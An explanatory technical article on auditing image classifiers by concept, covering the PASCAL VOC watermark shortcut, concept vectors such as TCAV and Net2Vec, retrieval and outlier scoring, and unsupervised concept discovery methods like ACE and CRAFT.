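# Auditing image classifiers by concept: retrieving images and detecting outliers in learned representations

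## What it means to audit an image classifier's representations by concept

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "horse", "car" or "train". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output, using numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the final scores agree with the labels that people gave to a large set of example pictures. Developers then measure the model's accuracy on a test set of labelled pictures kept out of training. A model can achieve high accuracy even if it bases its answers on the wrong part of the picture, especially when the training and test pictures come from the same source and share the same incidental patterns.

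The best-known case concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decisions. They clustered the resulting maps and found that many "horse" decisions relied on a copyright watermark, often in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images had one. Removing the watermark stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". According to Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the images came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright notice. The competition's organisers and participants overlooked this for years.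 Relying on a cue that is unrelated to the object is usually called "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse of around 1900 that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the reactions of the person asking.

The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small patches, rather than a deep neural network. A deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC images also reached excellent accuracy, but it relied on the horse and the rider, and removing the watermark left its decision virtually unchanged. So inspecting the data alone will not show whether a flaw in it has become a flaw in a given model. Neural networks can also rely on the watermark, though. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports high relevance on it in two horse images, even in a deliberately cautious explanation. That explanation uses a procedure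 that Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, which computes many explanations under slightly different network weights and keeps the 5th percentile of each pixel's values. A pixel whose 5th percentile is positive is positive in 95% of the explanations.

An audit by concept looks for faults of this kind in the numbers a classifier computes between receiving a picture and assigning a label. The auditor picks a property that people can name, then examines which images the model represents similarly with respect to that property and which it represents unusually.

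### Activation maps, tokens and points in a space

A convolutional layer contains filters, each a small block of weights. The layer slides each filter across its input and, at every position, multiplies the filter's weights by the input values and adds the products. The sums form a grid called the filter's activation map, whose values are high where the input matches the filter's pattern. A layer with C filters produces C maps, or channels, each with H rows and W columns.

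Each value in a filter's map depends on only a limited region of the picture, its receptive field, which is larger in deeper layers. As Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, the output keeps the picture's layout, so its lower left corner corresponds to the picture's lower left corner. If a filter responded to printed lettering, its map for a horse photo with a watermark in the lower left would be bright in that corner and dark elsewhere.

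A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch by a vector (a list of numbers) called a token. A common version divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and uses 768 numbers for each. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of the others, so information can pass between distant patches even in an early layer. The network computes the mixing weights afresh for each picture. Many transformers add one more token for the image as a whole. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) leaves out this extra token and puts the patch tokens back into rows and columns. The result has the same form as a stack of activation maps, so the same analysis applies to both kinds of network, although a transformer's tokens align only approximately with the picture because each has already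 absorbed something from the rest.

Either output can be treated as a set of points. At one position of a convolutional layer, the values of the C channels are the coordinates of a point in a C-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A patch token is already such a point. To represent a whole image by one point, an auditor can average over all positions or use the whole-image token. This geometry is useful if, as Mikriukov and colleagues explicitly assume, examples of the same category tend to activate similar filters in a well-trained network, so that similar things end up close together.

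### Concepts, and how they spread out

A concept is a visual property that people can name, such as "striped", "wheel", "car" or "watermark", and that can apply to an image or a region of it. A single channel rarely matches one concept, because it often responds to several properties, and each property usually involves more than one channel. Many methods therefore represent a concept by a concept vector, a direction in the activation space.

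The vector has one weight per channel. At each position, multiply every channel's value by its weight and add up the products:

score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v_C a_C

A high score means the concept is probably present there. Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for lettering and one for grass, and the vector for "watermark" is (2, −1). A position over the watermark with values (3, 0.5) scores 5.5, and a position over the meadow with values (0.2, 4) scores −3.6. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts these scores to 0.996 and 0.03. Keeping all positions above 0.5 gives a mask that outlines the watermark.

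A single vector may summarize a concept poorly. The representations of "car" in a thousand pictures form a cloud in the activation space, called the concept distribution. To map it, Mikriukov and colleagues fit a separate vector, called a local concept embedding, to each image. The cloud may have several dense regions, each of which is a sub-concept. In two object detectors, "car" split into near, mid-distance and distant cars. A horse classifier that relies on the watermark might similarly have two clusters for "horse", one with the watermark and one without, even though it wasn't trained to separate them.

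The distributions of two concepts that people distinguish can also overlap, which is called concept confusion. "Car", "truck" and "bus" are a recurring example in the same study. The network is not always the cause, since some of the overlap came from annotators who had marked the same vehicle as both a car and a truck.

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Samek and Müller describe further cases in which a model recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails. Such a model would presumably do badly with a boat on a trailer. A concept is spurious only in relation to a particular label. "Watermark", for example, would be the right concept to use in a program that sorts out copyrighted pictures.

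### Ranking by closeness, and flagging the unusual

The first operation of the audit is concept retrieval. The auditor takes the representation of a concept in one image as the query, measures its distance to the corresponding representations in a collection, and sorts the collection by the result. Two measures are common. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between points u and v:

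√((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (u_C − v_C)²)

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u₁v₁ + … + u_C v_C divided by the product of their lengths. Whatever their lengths, it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The choice between cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can change the ranking. For the query (3, 4), the point (6, 8) has a cosine similarity of 1 but lies 5 units away, while (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.96 and lies only 1.4 units away. Cosine similarity therefore ranks (6, 8) first, while Euclidean distance ranks (4, 3) first. Roughly, cosine similarity compares which pattern is present, and Euclidean distance also depends on how strong it is.

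Now suppose the query is a watermarked image of a horse. Its nearest neighbours might be watermarked horses in many poses, perhaps with a watermarked dog among them, while unmarked horses in the same pose as the query rank much lower. The auditor then has good reason to suspect that the watermark is what makes the representations similar.

The second operation flags atypical images among those that share a concept. A simple way, which Mikriukov and colleagues use, is to add up each image's Euclidean distances to all the others and inspect the images with the largest sums. In the watermark example, suppose 100 horse images form two tight clusters a distance d apart, 20 with the mark and 80 without. Each marked image has a sum of about 80d and each unmarked one about 20d, so the marked images are ranked first. With 50 images in each cluster, however, all the sums would be about equal, and the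 ranking would not separate the marked images from the rest. The result also depends on what the points represent, because a vector for the whole image will include the corner with the watermark, while one that describes only the animal may miss it.

Mikriukov and colleagues' inspections give an idea of what else such lists bring up:

- **Wrong labels.** One flagged capybara had a faulty annotation, which marked only the animal's contour and left the inside empty. Double labels showed up as nearly identical vectors under two different names.
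- **Missing data.** A query with people playing baseball returned people engaged in other sports, skiing among them, with no stadium in sight. The researchers take such mismatches as a hint that the training data lack examples.
- **Merged categories.** "Truck" turned out to cover vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and they suggest splitting it.

Both operations describe what the network represents, but a network may represent a shortcut such as the watermark without its final decision depending on it. Testing for that dependence requires changing the image and checking whether the answer changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues have strong evidence because they also did this and the answer changed.

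### Outliers, unfamiliar inputs and mistakes

A concept-level outlier is an image whose representation of a concept lies far from those of other images with the same concept. Concept-level outliers are easy to confuse with two other kinds of problematic image. An image is often more than one of these at once, but it can be any one of them alone.

A classifier may well label a close-up showing only a horse's ear and mane as "horse", and its training data may contain plenty of ears and manes. But the image lacks most of the features that usually identify a horse, so its representation could lie far from the rest. Mikriukov and colleagues found such images among their outliers, including a "person" of whom only a hand was visible.

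An out-of-distribution input lies outside the range of data the model was trained on. For example, an ordinary photograph of a capybara is out-of-distribution for a horse classifier whose training set had no capybaras. The classifier can still correctly answer "no horse", and the photograph is typical among capybara pictures.

A misclassified image is one that the classifier labels incorrectly. For example, a classifier that depends on a watermark to recognize horses will misclassify a standard side view of a horse in a field if someone has cropped out the watermark. This happens even though the horse is typical and the picture is well within the familiar range, since four fifths of the horse images in PASCAL VOC have no watermark.

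Detectors for out-of-distribution inputs are no substitute for a concept-level check. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that these detectors may miss an image whose concept and background are each familiar but rarely appear together, and that even when a detector flags an image, it is hard to tell which concept caused the flag. They also assume that models tend to fail on concept-level outliers, but they did not test this and list it as future work.

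### Scoring a detector and a ranking

Researchers mostly compare methods for flagging faulty images by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of faulty images that a detector catches against the share of sound images that it flags by mistake, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the detector ranks a random faulty image above a random sound one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Liznerski and colleagues, who treated one class of ImageNet images as normal and other classes as anomalies, report 0.56 for an autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and should rebuild anomalous ones badly) and 0.94 for their own method.

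Even when the AUROC is high, an auditor may have to check many sound images to find the faulty ones. If 10 images out of 10,000 are faulty and the AUROC is 0.95, about 500 sound images rank above a faulty one on average.

The usual score for retrieval is mAP@k, the mean average precision over the first k items. Precision at a given rank is the share of images up to that rank that are relevant. For example, if a query returns five images marked 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, where 1 means relevant and 0 means irrelevant, the precisions at the three relevant images are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, which add up to 2.42. Dividing this sum by a count of relevant items gives the query's average precision, and the mean over all queries is mAP@k.

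Average precision depends on the choice of divisor. Dividing by the number of relevant images among the five retrieved, here 3, gives 0.81, but under this method a list with one hit at the top and four misses gets a perfect 1. Dividing by the number of relevant images in the whole collection, say 10, gives 0.24, and even a flawless list of five could not exceed 0.5.

Published definitions do not always make clear which divisor is used. Mikriukov and colleagues say they divide by "the number of relevant items" for the query, which reads like the second version. But their scores fall as k grows, which cannot happen with a fixed divisor because a longer list can only add to the sum. Their divisor must in practice grow with k, as in the first version. Two mAP@k figures are comparable only when both use the same divisor.

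## 2017 to 2018: labelled concepts as single units and directions

The earliest methods for linking a network's activations to named concepts started from pictures that people had already labelled. Three of them appeared between April 2017 and January 2018. One represents a concept as a single channel, another as a weighted sum of channels, and the third as a direction that separates two sets of pictures.

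### One channel for one concept

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) checked which concept each channel's activation map outlines best. They call a channel a unit. To do this, they merged several labelled datasets into one called Broden, which covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of its labels are pixel-accurate outlines.

For each unit k, the method finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures. It enlarges the activation map of picture x to the picture's size and keeps the positions above the threshold, which gives a mask M_k(x). It then compares this mask with the human outline L_c(x) of concept c:

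IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The score, called intersection over union, is the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with each area summed over the pictures. If a unit's masks cover 3,000 pixels, the wheels in the same pictures cover 5,000, and 2,000 pixels belong to both, the union is 6,000 pixels and the score is 2,000/6,000, or about 0.33.

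Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and they label it with its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is lenient, because an overlap of about 8% is enough when the unit's masks and the concept have equal areas. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Raters checked the labels by looking at the picture regions that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, here trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, people had found a clear meaning for 194 of the 256 units. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found in that layer. A unit that responds to something outside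 Broden's vocabulary cannot get a good label. Later methods address this gap by discovering concepts without labels.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They randomly rotated the last layer's activation space, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The next layer can undo such a rotation, so the network's classifications need not change, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned some concepts with individual units, although a unit that matches a concept need not contain everything the layer represents about it.

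### One weight per channel

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much a single channel leaves out. They kept the thresholds T_k but gave every channel a weight w_k, and predicted the concept's mask from the weighted sum:

M(x; w) = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k] )

Here A_k(x) is the activation map, the bracketed term is 1 where the map exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts the weights, which form the concept vector, so that the predicted masks match the human outlines as closely as possible. If only one weight is nonzero, the method reduces to scoring a single unit, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

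They fitted vectors for 682 Broden concepts in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The weighted sum of channels equalled or beat the best single channel for 91.6% of the concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. Most of the exceptions were concepts with fewer than 100 example pictures or objects that filled less than 1% of the picture. In the fifth layer, performance peaked at about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. A single channel could also respond to several concepts, such as the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

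For many pictures of dogs and trains, the best single channel did not overlap the object. Researchers don't see these failures when they display only the pictures that activate a channel most strongly, so Fong and Vedaldi propose showing examples from every tenth of the score range.

Their vectors also make it possible to compare concepts, but a concept's nearest neighbours depend on what the vectors are fitted to predict. With vectors fitted to outlines, the nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" and "horse", with cosine similarities of 0.81 and 0.73. When they fitted vectors to predict whether a dog was present anywhere in the picture, the nearest were "muzzle" and "paw". An auditor who ranks images with each of these "dog" vectors could therefore get different lists from the same layer.

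### A direction, and its effect on the class score

Outlines take a lot of work to draw. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, needed only a set of pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures. In one case, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. They ran both sets through the network, recorded the activations in one layer, and trained a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. Their "concept activation vector" is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side. Unlike the vector in Net2Vec, it has a separate weight for every channel at every position.

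The next step, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), examines whether the concept affects the answer. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for picture x, h_k the part of the network that turns them into the score for class k, and v the concept vector. The sensitivity of the class score is

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h_k lists how much the score changes per small change in each activation. With two activations, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) give 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the pictures X_k of class k for which this holds:

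TCAV = |{x in X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|

If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so 0.8 could mean that stripes matter a lot or very little. Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

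Their main test used pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to see which cue each network relied on. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when more of the captions were wrong. The TCAV scores closely followed these patterns. Fifty people using saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The design is convincing because the researchers had independent evidence of what the networks used, but the written results cover only two object classes.

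They also sorted pictures by cosine similarity to a concept vector. This was an early form of concept retrieval, in which the query is a vector fitted to many example pictures. The top three pictures of stripes for the concept "CEO" were pinstripes, and the top three pictures of neckties for "model women" showed women wearing neckties. Kim and colleagues suggest that such sorting can reveal biases in the example pictures. The CEO examples presumably contained many suits, so a vector for "suit" would separate them from random pictures about as well. They show only a few pictures from either end of each list and give no retrieval score, which is not enough to establish how reliable the rankings are.

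### Concepts that form several clusters

All three methods assume that one unit or one direction represents the concept in every picture. If a network represents tiger stripes and zebra stripes differently, a single vector may detect the stripes on one animal and miss them on the other. The method then cannot distinguish the missed pictures from pictures without stripes. Partly for this reason, Mikriukov and colleagues, who fit a vector to each picture, use Network Dissection and Net2Vec as baselines.

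*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) shows why a network can classify well without representing a concept as a single direction. A network could place the paper's four example classes at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, so the network can classify all four animals. But no straight line separates the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the plain ones (lions and cows), so a linear classifier cannot find the boundary even though the network keeps the two groups apart.

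They replace the direction with a region. A kernel κ is a function of two points that is larger the closer they are. The concept density at a point h is the average closeness to the N positive examples minus the average closeness to the N negative ones:

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, positive example) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, negative example)

With κ = e^(−d²), where d is the distance, and one example per corner, the density is 0.48 at both striped corners, −0.48 at both plain corners and 0 in the centre. In practice, a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the examples, sets the region's boundary. TCAR, the counterpart of the TCAV score, is the share of a class's pictures whose representations fall inside the region.

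The region-based classifiers recognised concepts in new examples more accurately than linear ones did, especially in deep layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared each score with the true share of examples in a class that show the concept. The correlations for TCAR and TCAV were 0.86 and 0.52 on a set of bird photographs with 112 concepts, 1.00 and 0.60 on handwritten digits, and 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeat recordings. This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates how often a concept is present while TCAV measures whether the class score responds to it. The accuracy result is the better argument for regions, but a region has no single direction along which to test the class score.

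### When a fitted direction misleads

A linear classifier can perfectly separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it, even if its weights point in a different direction from the change that the concept causes. Suppose a watermark adds 1 to the first of two channels, while the brightness of the picture adds the same amount g to both. Marked pictures lie at (1 + g, g) and unmarked ones at (g, g). The weights (1, −1) cancel the brightness and give 1 for every marked picture and 0 for every unmarked one. But adding a watermark moves a picture along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the weights. A class score that increases with the second channel and ignores the first does not respond to the watermark, yet its sensitivity along (1, −1) is negative, so TCAV would make the watermark appear to count against the class.

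*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proves that this divergence occurs in a more general two-dimensional case with random noise. To avoid it, they use the difference of means, which is the average activation of the pictures with the concept minus the average of those without it. In the example, this gives (1, 0) if both groups are equally bright on average.

They tested both kinds of vector on three datasets into which they had built known concepts, such as a timestamp on skin photographs. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, but the classifier weights separated the pictures better. The first comparison suits their method, because they define the true direction as the change in activations when the concept is added to a picture, which is itself a difference. Still, this is the direction that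 matters for a test of sensitivity. On synthetic birds whose class depends on a single body part, the difference of means gave the strongest possible TCAV result for two of three networks, while classifier weights gave weaker results. No method reached the strongest possible result for the third network.

The gain in repairing a model was less consistent. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to ignore the timestamp and measured how much of the evidence for a decision still fell on it. In VGG16, the share dropped from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 54% with the best classifier weights. In ResNet18, the share hardly changed with either method. With the difference of means, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% on pictures with the timestamp added, but fell from 84% to 76% on clean pictures. Pahde and colleagues think classifier weights may be better for deciding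 whether a concept is present, and ranking pictures by concept is closer to that task than to testing sensitivity.

Both vectors can pick up other things that the example pictures have in common besides the concept. If most watermarked examples show horses, both vectors will partly represent horses. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement, and found that it made the TCAV results uninterpretable in a skin cancer application. The choice of pictures without the concept also changed what a vector meant. A vector can also depend on position, representing stripes on the left of the picture rather than stripes in general. They advise fitting vectors in several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts, and plotting where in the picture each vector responds.

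High accuracy on held-out pictures does not rule out these problems. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a classifier to detect horses and collected pictures without a horse that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second classifier with only these mistakes as its "horse" examples. Across 148 concepts, the classifiers trained on mistakes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones, although they had never seen the concept in training. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity is expected, because the first classifier selected the second one's examples. The 74% accuracy is harder to explain this way, and it means that an auditor cannot take accuracy as proof that a vector represents its label. In their comparison, vectors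 matched their concepts better when the method used the same weights at every position and took the concept's location into account. Net2Vec does both, but it needs outlines of the concept.

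## From 2019: finding concepts without labels in convolutional networks

Network Dissection, Net2Vec and TCAV all require someone to choose a concept and illustrate it with examples. An auditor can use them to test whether a classifier relies on watermarks, but only after thinking of watermarks, and the organisers of PASCAL VOC overlooked the ones in their dataset for years. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, object that the possible concepts are endless and that people may pick the wrong ones. More labelling does not solve this, because annotators label only what they expect to matter.

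Discovery methods search the activations for recurring patterns and display example images of each. A person then decides what each pattern represents, rather than choosing a concept in advance. *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a 2022 review, divides these methods into those that cluster activations and those that factorise a matrix of activations.

### Clustering pieces of images

Automated concept-based explanation (ACE), a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, cuts the images of one class into segments, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In their main experiment, they took 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and cut every image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. They resized each segment and padded it with grey to fit the input size of the classifier, Inception-V3, then recorded the segment's activations in a late layer.

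K-means clustering then sorts a class's segments into 25 groups. The algorithm places 25 centres in the activation space, assigns each segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until the groups barely change. Each group is a candidate concept, and TCAV scores its importance for the class.

Before scoring, ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster centre. It also keeps a cluster only if it meets at least one of three conditions: its segments come from more than half of the images; they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images; or there are more than twice as many segments as images.

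This makes the clusters easier to understand, but it can remove what an auditor is looking for. Fifty images yield 7,250 segments, and 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000, so ACE discards at least 86% of them. Suppose 10 of the 50 images show a watermarked horse, about the same share as in PASCAL VOC. Ten is less than a quarter of the images, so ACE keeps the watermark cluster only if it has more than 100 segments, or over ten per marked image. A small mark in one corner would probably not produce that many. Ghorbani and colleagues remove outlying segments because they consider them either meaningless or part of a concept too rare in the class to form a cluster, but an auditor may be interested in those rare concepts.

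ACE is better suited to cues that appear in nearly every image. For "basketball", it ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. They also pasted segments of each class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. Jerseys seemed to be enough for it to predict "basketball". The earlier methods could not have discovered this, because nobody had labelled jerseys as a concept to test.

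Thirty people also tried to find the odd one out among six image segments. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with human-labelled concepts. ACE had already removed the least typical segments from its clusters, which must have made the task easier. ACE also returned some apparent duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. The researchers could not tell whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether the clustering had split one concept into three.

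### Factorising the activations

K-means assigns each segment to exactly one concept, even if it shows several. Non-negative matrix factorisation instead describes each item as a sum of concepts in different amounts. Put the activations in a matrix A, with one row per item and one column per channel. The method looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

A ≈ UW, with no negative entries in U or W

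Each row of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of every concept one item contains. Because no entry is negative, concepts can only add to one another. This fits the many convolutional networks whose channels have no negative outputs.

Suppose a layer has three channels and the factorisation finds two concept vectors, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Four images might then have these values:

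| Image | Activations (row of A) | Concept 1 (first column of U) | Concept 2 (second column of U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 4, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 4) | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | (2, 4, 6) | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The amounts for image 1 give 3 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 2) = (6, 4, 2). To retrieve images for concept 1, the auditor sorts them by the first column of U, which gives the order 1, 4, 3, 2. Sorting by the second column, for concept 2, gives 3, 2, 1, 4. Sorting by the middle channel would work poorly, because its value is 4 for both image 1 and image 3, although image 1 contains three times as much of concept 1. If the first few images for a concept all have a watermark, the auditor can name the concept "watermark". For a new image, the auditor keeps W fixed and fits only the amounts, so activations of (2, 2, 2) give an amount of 1 for each concept.

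The fit is exact here, but with real activations it is approximate. The algorithm alternates between the two matrices, improving one while holding the other fixed, until small changes no longer improve the fit. Other solutions may fit about as well, so a second run may produce different concepts and rank the images differently.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, applied the factorisation to activation maps, with one row of A for each position in each image. This avoids cutting out segments. They can also measure what the description loses by feeding UW back into the network in place of A. With 30 or more concepts per class, the network's accuracy fell by 2 to 5%.

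Zhang and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the concepts. They showed 157 participants an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five sets of examples showed the same concept, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, participants were right 74% of the time with factorisation, 66% with clustering and 38% with principal components, which are directions of greatest variation at right angles to one another. On bird photographs the figures were 81%, 79% and 57%. Factorisation beat clustering by a statistically significant margin only in a third test, with Inception-V3 (63% against 45%). Every test image came from the 10% that showed the concept most strongly, so the results support the top of a ranking but don't establish how far down the list the images still belong together.

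*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factorises the activations of image crops, which need no grey filling that could itself influence the activations. The method uses images that the model assigned to a class, including misclassified ones, because analysing only correct answers could miss biases and failures. For example, a ResNet50 labelled an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, and the researchers suggest that the training images of shovels often showed people in ski pants clearing snow.

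If a concept is hard to name, CRAFT splits it into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of it and factorising their activations again in an earlier layer. People who saw a crop alongside crops from the concept and crops from the sub-concept thought it fitted better with the sub-concept about 75% of the time. To estimate a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amounts in U by random factors between 0 and 1 and rebuilds the activations. It then measures how much of the variation in the class score depends on that concept, including its interactions with others.

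Fel and colleagues also measured how well people could predict the model's answers on new images after studying explanations of it. Each score is the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who studied without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. In a task about bias, with huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, ACE 1.15 and the best heatmap method 1.34. In a task with leaves, which untrained people find hard to tell apart, CRAFT scored 1.15 and ACE 1.05. The third task, understanding complex failures in telling red foxes from kit foxes, is perhaps the closest to an audit in which nobody knows the fault beforehand. CRAFT scored 0.87 and ACE 0.78 on it, so participants did worse than people without explanations, and none of the heatmap methods helped either.

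### What clustering, components and factors have in common

Clustering, principal components and non-negative factorisation can all be written as the same problem. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, call it dictionary learning, with the concept vectors in W as the dictionary. Each method chooses U and W to minimise the sum of squared differences between A and UW, under a different restriction:

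- K-means allows one 1 in each row of U and zeros elsewhere, so an item gets exactly one concept.
- Principal component analysis requires the concept vectors to be at right angles and allows negative amounts.
- Non-negative factorisation allows any amounts and vectors without negative entries.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers later applied to vision transformers, solve it with a small network that computes U and keeps most amounts at zero.

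In the example with four images, k-means would have to assign image 1 to one concept, although it contains both. Principal components capture variation, so they may miss something that hardly varies within a class, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs. For the same reason, an auditor who analyses one class at a time this way could miss a watermark that appears in every image in that class.

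The researchers compared the three methods on three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. Their results for ResNet50 were:

| Measure | K-means | Non-negative factorisation | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in rebuilding A (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Share of zeros in U | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Change in concepts between data samples (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
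| Distance of rebuilt points from real ones (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The paper defines the second measure as the share of non-zero amounts, but the value for k-means makes sense only as a share of zeros. Fel and colleagues prefer non-negative factorisation as a compromise, and they found that the last layer before the class scores gave the best results overall. An auditor might give more weight to how stable the concepts are across samples, because the list of unusual images changes when the concepts do. K-means did best on that measure.

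A network may represent a pattern, such as the grass behind a St Bernard, without using it to classify the image. Fel and colleagues therefore also score each concept's importance for each image and group the images by their most important concept. For about 90% of lemon images, the most important concept was the texture of the peel. When it was a pile of round yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the images correctly. The same analysis linked a misclassified orange to the peel texture it shares with lemons.

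### Flagging images by their coefficients

ACE and the factorisation methods mainly explain how a network recognises a class. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) also uses discovered directions to find problematic images in the training data.

They average each activation map to get one point per image. Singular value decomposition then finds directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the points vary along them. It writes the matrix Φ, with one column per image, as

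Φ = UΣVᵀ

Here the columns of U are the directions (in CRAFT, U contains the amounts), and Σ contains their strengths. An image's coefficient on a direction is the weighted sum of its channel values, as with any concept vector.

To find the directions that affect the classification, the method next multiplies each coefficient by the sensitivity of the class score along the same direction. For each class, it averages these products over the images of that class, subtracts the average for all other classes, and divides by the standard deviation of the products for those other classes. The directions with the highest values become the candidate concepts for the class.

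One direction can still mix unrelated things. The top direction for "police van" responded to tyres, police graphics and the chests of dogs. To separate them, Graziani and colleagues take the images with the highest coefficients, use hierarchical clustering to choose the number of groups, and form the groups with k-means. They discard outliers and very small groups, for instance those with fewer than five images. The mean activation of each remaining group becomes a new concept vector. This gave one vector for the police graphics and another for dog fur, and the two are no longer at right angles. Another direction split into groups for babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Most directions formed a single group, whereas many individual channels formed two or more.

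The experiments used Inception-V3 and ImageNet. In each of ten questions, thirty people looked for the intruder among five masked images. They found it 88% of the time. They all named the concepts accurately, and agreement on the names was above 91% for every question. The researchers also removed each class's five main concepts by setting the associated weights to zero. Accuracy on validation images fell from 0.762 to 0.676, compared with 0.734 when they removed random weights. The network therefore depends more on the weights associated with these concepts than on random weights.

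To find outliers, the method computes the coefficients of all training images in the sample and isolates "10% of the representations that fall outside of the interquartile range". This could mean the most extreme 10% of all images, or 10% of the images outside the range. The second reading gives about 5% of all images, since the interquartile range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile and about half of the values on any direction lie outside it. A person then inspects the flagged images.

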